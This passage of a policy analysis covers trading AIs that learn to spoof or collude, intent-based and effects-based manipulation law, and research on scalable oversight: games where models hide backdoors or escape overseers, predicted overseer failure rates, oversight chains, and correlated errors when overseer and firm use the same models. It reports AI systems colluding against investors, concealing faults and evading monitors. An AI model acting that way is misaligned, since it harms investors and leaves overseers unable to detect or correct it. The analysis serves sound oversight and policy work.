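Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. Their main experiments had only two informed traders, both with perfect knowledge of the asset's value, and collusion generally weakened as that number rose towards nine. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second in a 6.5-hour trading day, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years.

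Firms can avoid that delay by training programs in simulated markets, which hedge funds often do, according to the study. But the programs in the study learned alongside each other. If two firms trained theirs separately, the programs might compete as usual when they met in a real market. An experiment could test this, and the result would greatly affect how worried an overseer should be.

The results of spoofing simulations depend heavily on how far prices respond to visible orders. Nandi and colleagues measured this response for five US shares on one day in 2012. An imbalance between buy and sell orders predicted price movements at least ten times as large, relative to the gap between buying and selling prices, for Microsoft and Intel as for Apple, Amazon and Google. Spoofing that is profitable in one share may therefore earn almost nothing in another, which a simulation with a single fixed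 response can't show.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because there was no secret agreement and no intent. The word does normally imply both. But the investors in the simulation lose the same money whatever the behaviour is called, so the useful question is whether the law should prohibit the result.

### Rules about intent and rules about effects

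Much US law on manipulation depends on a person's purpose. In futures markets, the ban on spoofing applies only if the trader intended to cancel the order. In share markets, it is illegal to move a price in order to induce others to trade. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires an agreement. If a firm's staff told a program only to maximise profit and it learned to spoof, a prosecutor might find nobody who meant to cancel the orders.

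The EU's Market Abuse Regulation focuses more on effects. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. A trader can defend an order by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. A separate EU directive requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional manipulation.

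| Conduct | Under a rule about intent | Under a rule about effects |
|---|---|---|
| A program learns to spoof | Someone must have meant to cancel the orders | Misleading signals may be enough |
| A program accidentally trades with itself | Probably no breach | Possibly a breach, even if nobody gained |
| Two programs learn to trade less | No breach without an agreement | The overseer must show what the competitive price would have been |
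| A pension fund's large purchase raises the price | No breach | No breach if the fund had a legitimate reason |

A rule that judges trades by their effects makes it easier to punish spoofing that an AI has learned, but it also puts more lawful traders at risk of being accused. It may not help much with an AI that has learned to trade less, since buying fewer shares sends no obviously false signal.

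Regulators can avoid some of these problems by requiring firms to control their software. US brokers with direct access to exchanges must have safeguards against erroneous orders, whether or not anyone intended them. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million under this rule after its faulty software sent more than 4 million orders when it was supposed to fill 212. Most US courts also accept recklessness in place of intent in securities fraud cases, so a firm could be liable if it ignored signs that its program was manipulating prices.

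*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can't excuse harm by saying its agent was unpredictable. Negligence law requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, and published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions. The argument applies better to a trading program that floods a market with orders than to one that trades slightly less than it should, because in the second case a court would first have to decide that trading too little is harmful.

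In a 2024 essay cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, the American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and favoured judging the programs and the people who use them by objective standards of behaviour. Strict liability would go further and make a company pay for the harm its agent causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Blycha and colleagues treat this as an open question and worry that companies might avoid using agents if they could not manage or insure the risk. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, with software that checks the agent's authority before it acts. They list testing this design as future work. An overseer could use it to identify who is responsible for an agent, but not to detect that two registered agents had stopped competing.

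California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may clarify what courts expect of developers. It concerns alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The claim concerns what the company knew and did, so the court can decide it without considering what an AI intended.

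The EU's AI Act is a poor fit for programs that keep learning. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that its intermittent monitoring is not enough for agents. A trading program could pass an inspection in January and learn to trade less aggressively by June without anyone changing its code.

### What happens as the capability gap widens?

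Dou and colleagues' programs are simple, and an overseer with access could work out what they do. An overseer may have more trouble with an AI that is more capable than its own. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one language model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it.

The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated *D* points below an opponent has a 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) chance of winning, or about 9% at a gap of 400. Each model had a general rating, from a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game. The researchers fitted lines showing how these game ratings rise with general ability, then used them to predict the overseer's success against a model 400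 points stronger.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from greater ability? | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group conversation | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model hid in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI escaping from its developer | Overseer | 9.4% |

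The overseer does badly at this gap in all four games, including Debate, where its result is much higher but a judge who flips a coin would be right 50% of the time. It is predicted to do even worse as the gap grows.

These figures are predictions. In the Backdoor Code games that were played, even the strongest opponents beat the weakest overseers only slightly more than half the time, so the 10% depends on extending the fitted lines well beyond the models tested. Stronger models did better mainly because more of their faults worked, and their working faults were no more likely than weaker models' to get past the overseer.

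Engels and colleagues also examined chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one. Adding steps makes each check easier because the gap in ability is smaller, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the overseer and the model it checks are evenly matched at a game when their general ability is equal. A single check across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time. Two checks across 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time.

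If the game instead gives the overseer a 600-point advantage at equal ability, a single check across the same gap succeeds 76% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 83% of the time, though a third step lowers the figure slightly. Chains therefore help only when checking is easier than cheating, and otherwise make things worse. An audit office could apply this by asking companies for evidence that is easy to check, such as a bank's own confirmation of a balance, before spending money on more layers of review.

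### How much do the games resemble an audit?

Backdoor Code comes closest to an audit, because the overseer checks a finished piece of work for something wrong. But the overseer has only one short program to check, while an auditor may have millions of records and no idea which ones matter. The villagers in Mafia also know that somebody is guilty, whereas an auditor usually doesn't and has to avoid accusing honest firms. The models were also told to deceive. Engels and colleagues say that models trained to deceive over time would make a more realistic test, and that talking about escape in a wargame is very different from escaping.

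People can also work with the overseer's AI. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who used an unreliable chatbot to answer difficult questions did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it. But the chatbot wasn't trying to mislead them, so the result applies more to an auditor's own assistant than to the AI under audit.

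Researchers have more recently also looked for ways to limit what an AI does, so that safety depends less on catching misconduct afterwards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' work but does not repeat their games. It develops a method, with mathematical guarantees, for making agents act more cautiously while in use. A company would have to build the method into its own operations, so an outside overseer would still have to confirm that it was running.

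### When both sides use the same models

An overseer can match the capability of a firm's AI by using the same model, but then both may make the same mistakes. Suppose the firm's AI misses 10% of false invoices and so does the auditor's. Out of 10,000 false invoices, about 100 would get past both if their errors are unrelated, but 1,000 might if they use the same model in the same way. The auditor would also see that its results agree closely with the firm's own checks, and could mistake this for evidence that the accounts are sound.

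This could affect many firms at once, since about three-quarters of the financial firms and AI vendors in the Cambridge survey rely on OpenAI. Buying from a different developer would help only if that developer's models make different mistakes. An auditor can test this by giving several models the same records with known errors and counting how many errors they all miss. Comparing each model's overall accuracy would not show whether they miss the same errors.

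In Dou and colleagues' simulation of a market with a lot of random trading, both trading programs wrongly learned that large orders were bad, and both earned more as a result. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, calls this "homogenized learning biases". If an overseer trained the same kind of program to recognise normal trading, that program could learn the same bias and treat the avoidance of large orders as normal. This is only a possibility, because the simulations did not include an overseer.

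Regulators could try to prevent collusion by limiting how complex trading programs may be or how much they remember. According to Dou and colleagues, such limits might stop the programs from punishing each other but make the second kind of error worse. A regulator that wrote such a rule after studying only quiet markets might worsen that error in noisy ones.

### Advantages that the games leave out

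Each of the four games gives the overseer one opponent and no outside help, whereas an auditor can come back later, ask other people and compare records. If a single audit has a 10% chance of catching a continuing fraud, ten independent audits have a 65% chance of catching it. But ten audits that use the same model and records are not independent, and may all miss it for the same reason.

An overseer can also check old records with newer tools, as CMS could with diagnoses from 2018. Even if its AI is two years behind the firms', it has an advantage with records more than two years old, because its AI is better than what the firms had at the time. The shortened retention periods for the US audit trail would leave it about a year to use that advantage, and no time for options market makers' quotes.

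Whistleblowers could be less help with an AI-run operation, because fewer employees would see what it does. Competitors and customers can still complain, as Jane Street says a fund manager did about it, but only if they notice that something is wrong. The investors in the collusion simulation would see only a slightly worse price, with nothing to show that two programs had stopped competing.

Comparing one organisation's records with another's can expose a false statement, as in the Hugging Face investigation, but it does not help detect learned collusion in trading, because the records of the trades are all true.

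The power to punish later could still deter learned collusion, because a trading firm could run its programs against each other in a simulator before using them and change any that hold back. The threat of a fine would give it a reason to do this only if the law treats the programs' restraint as a breach.
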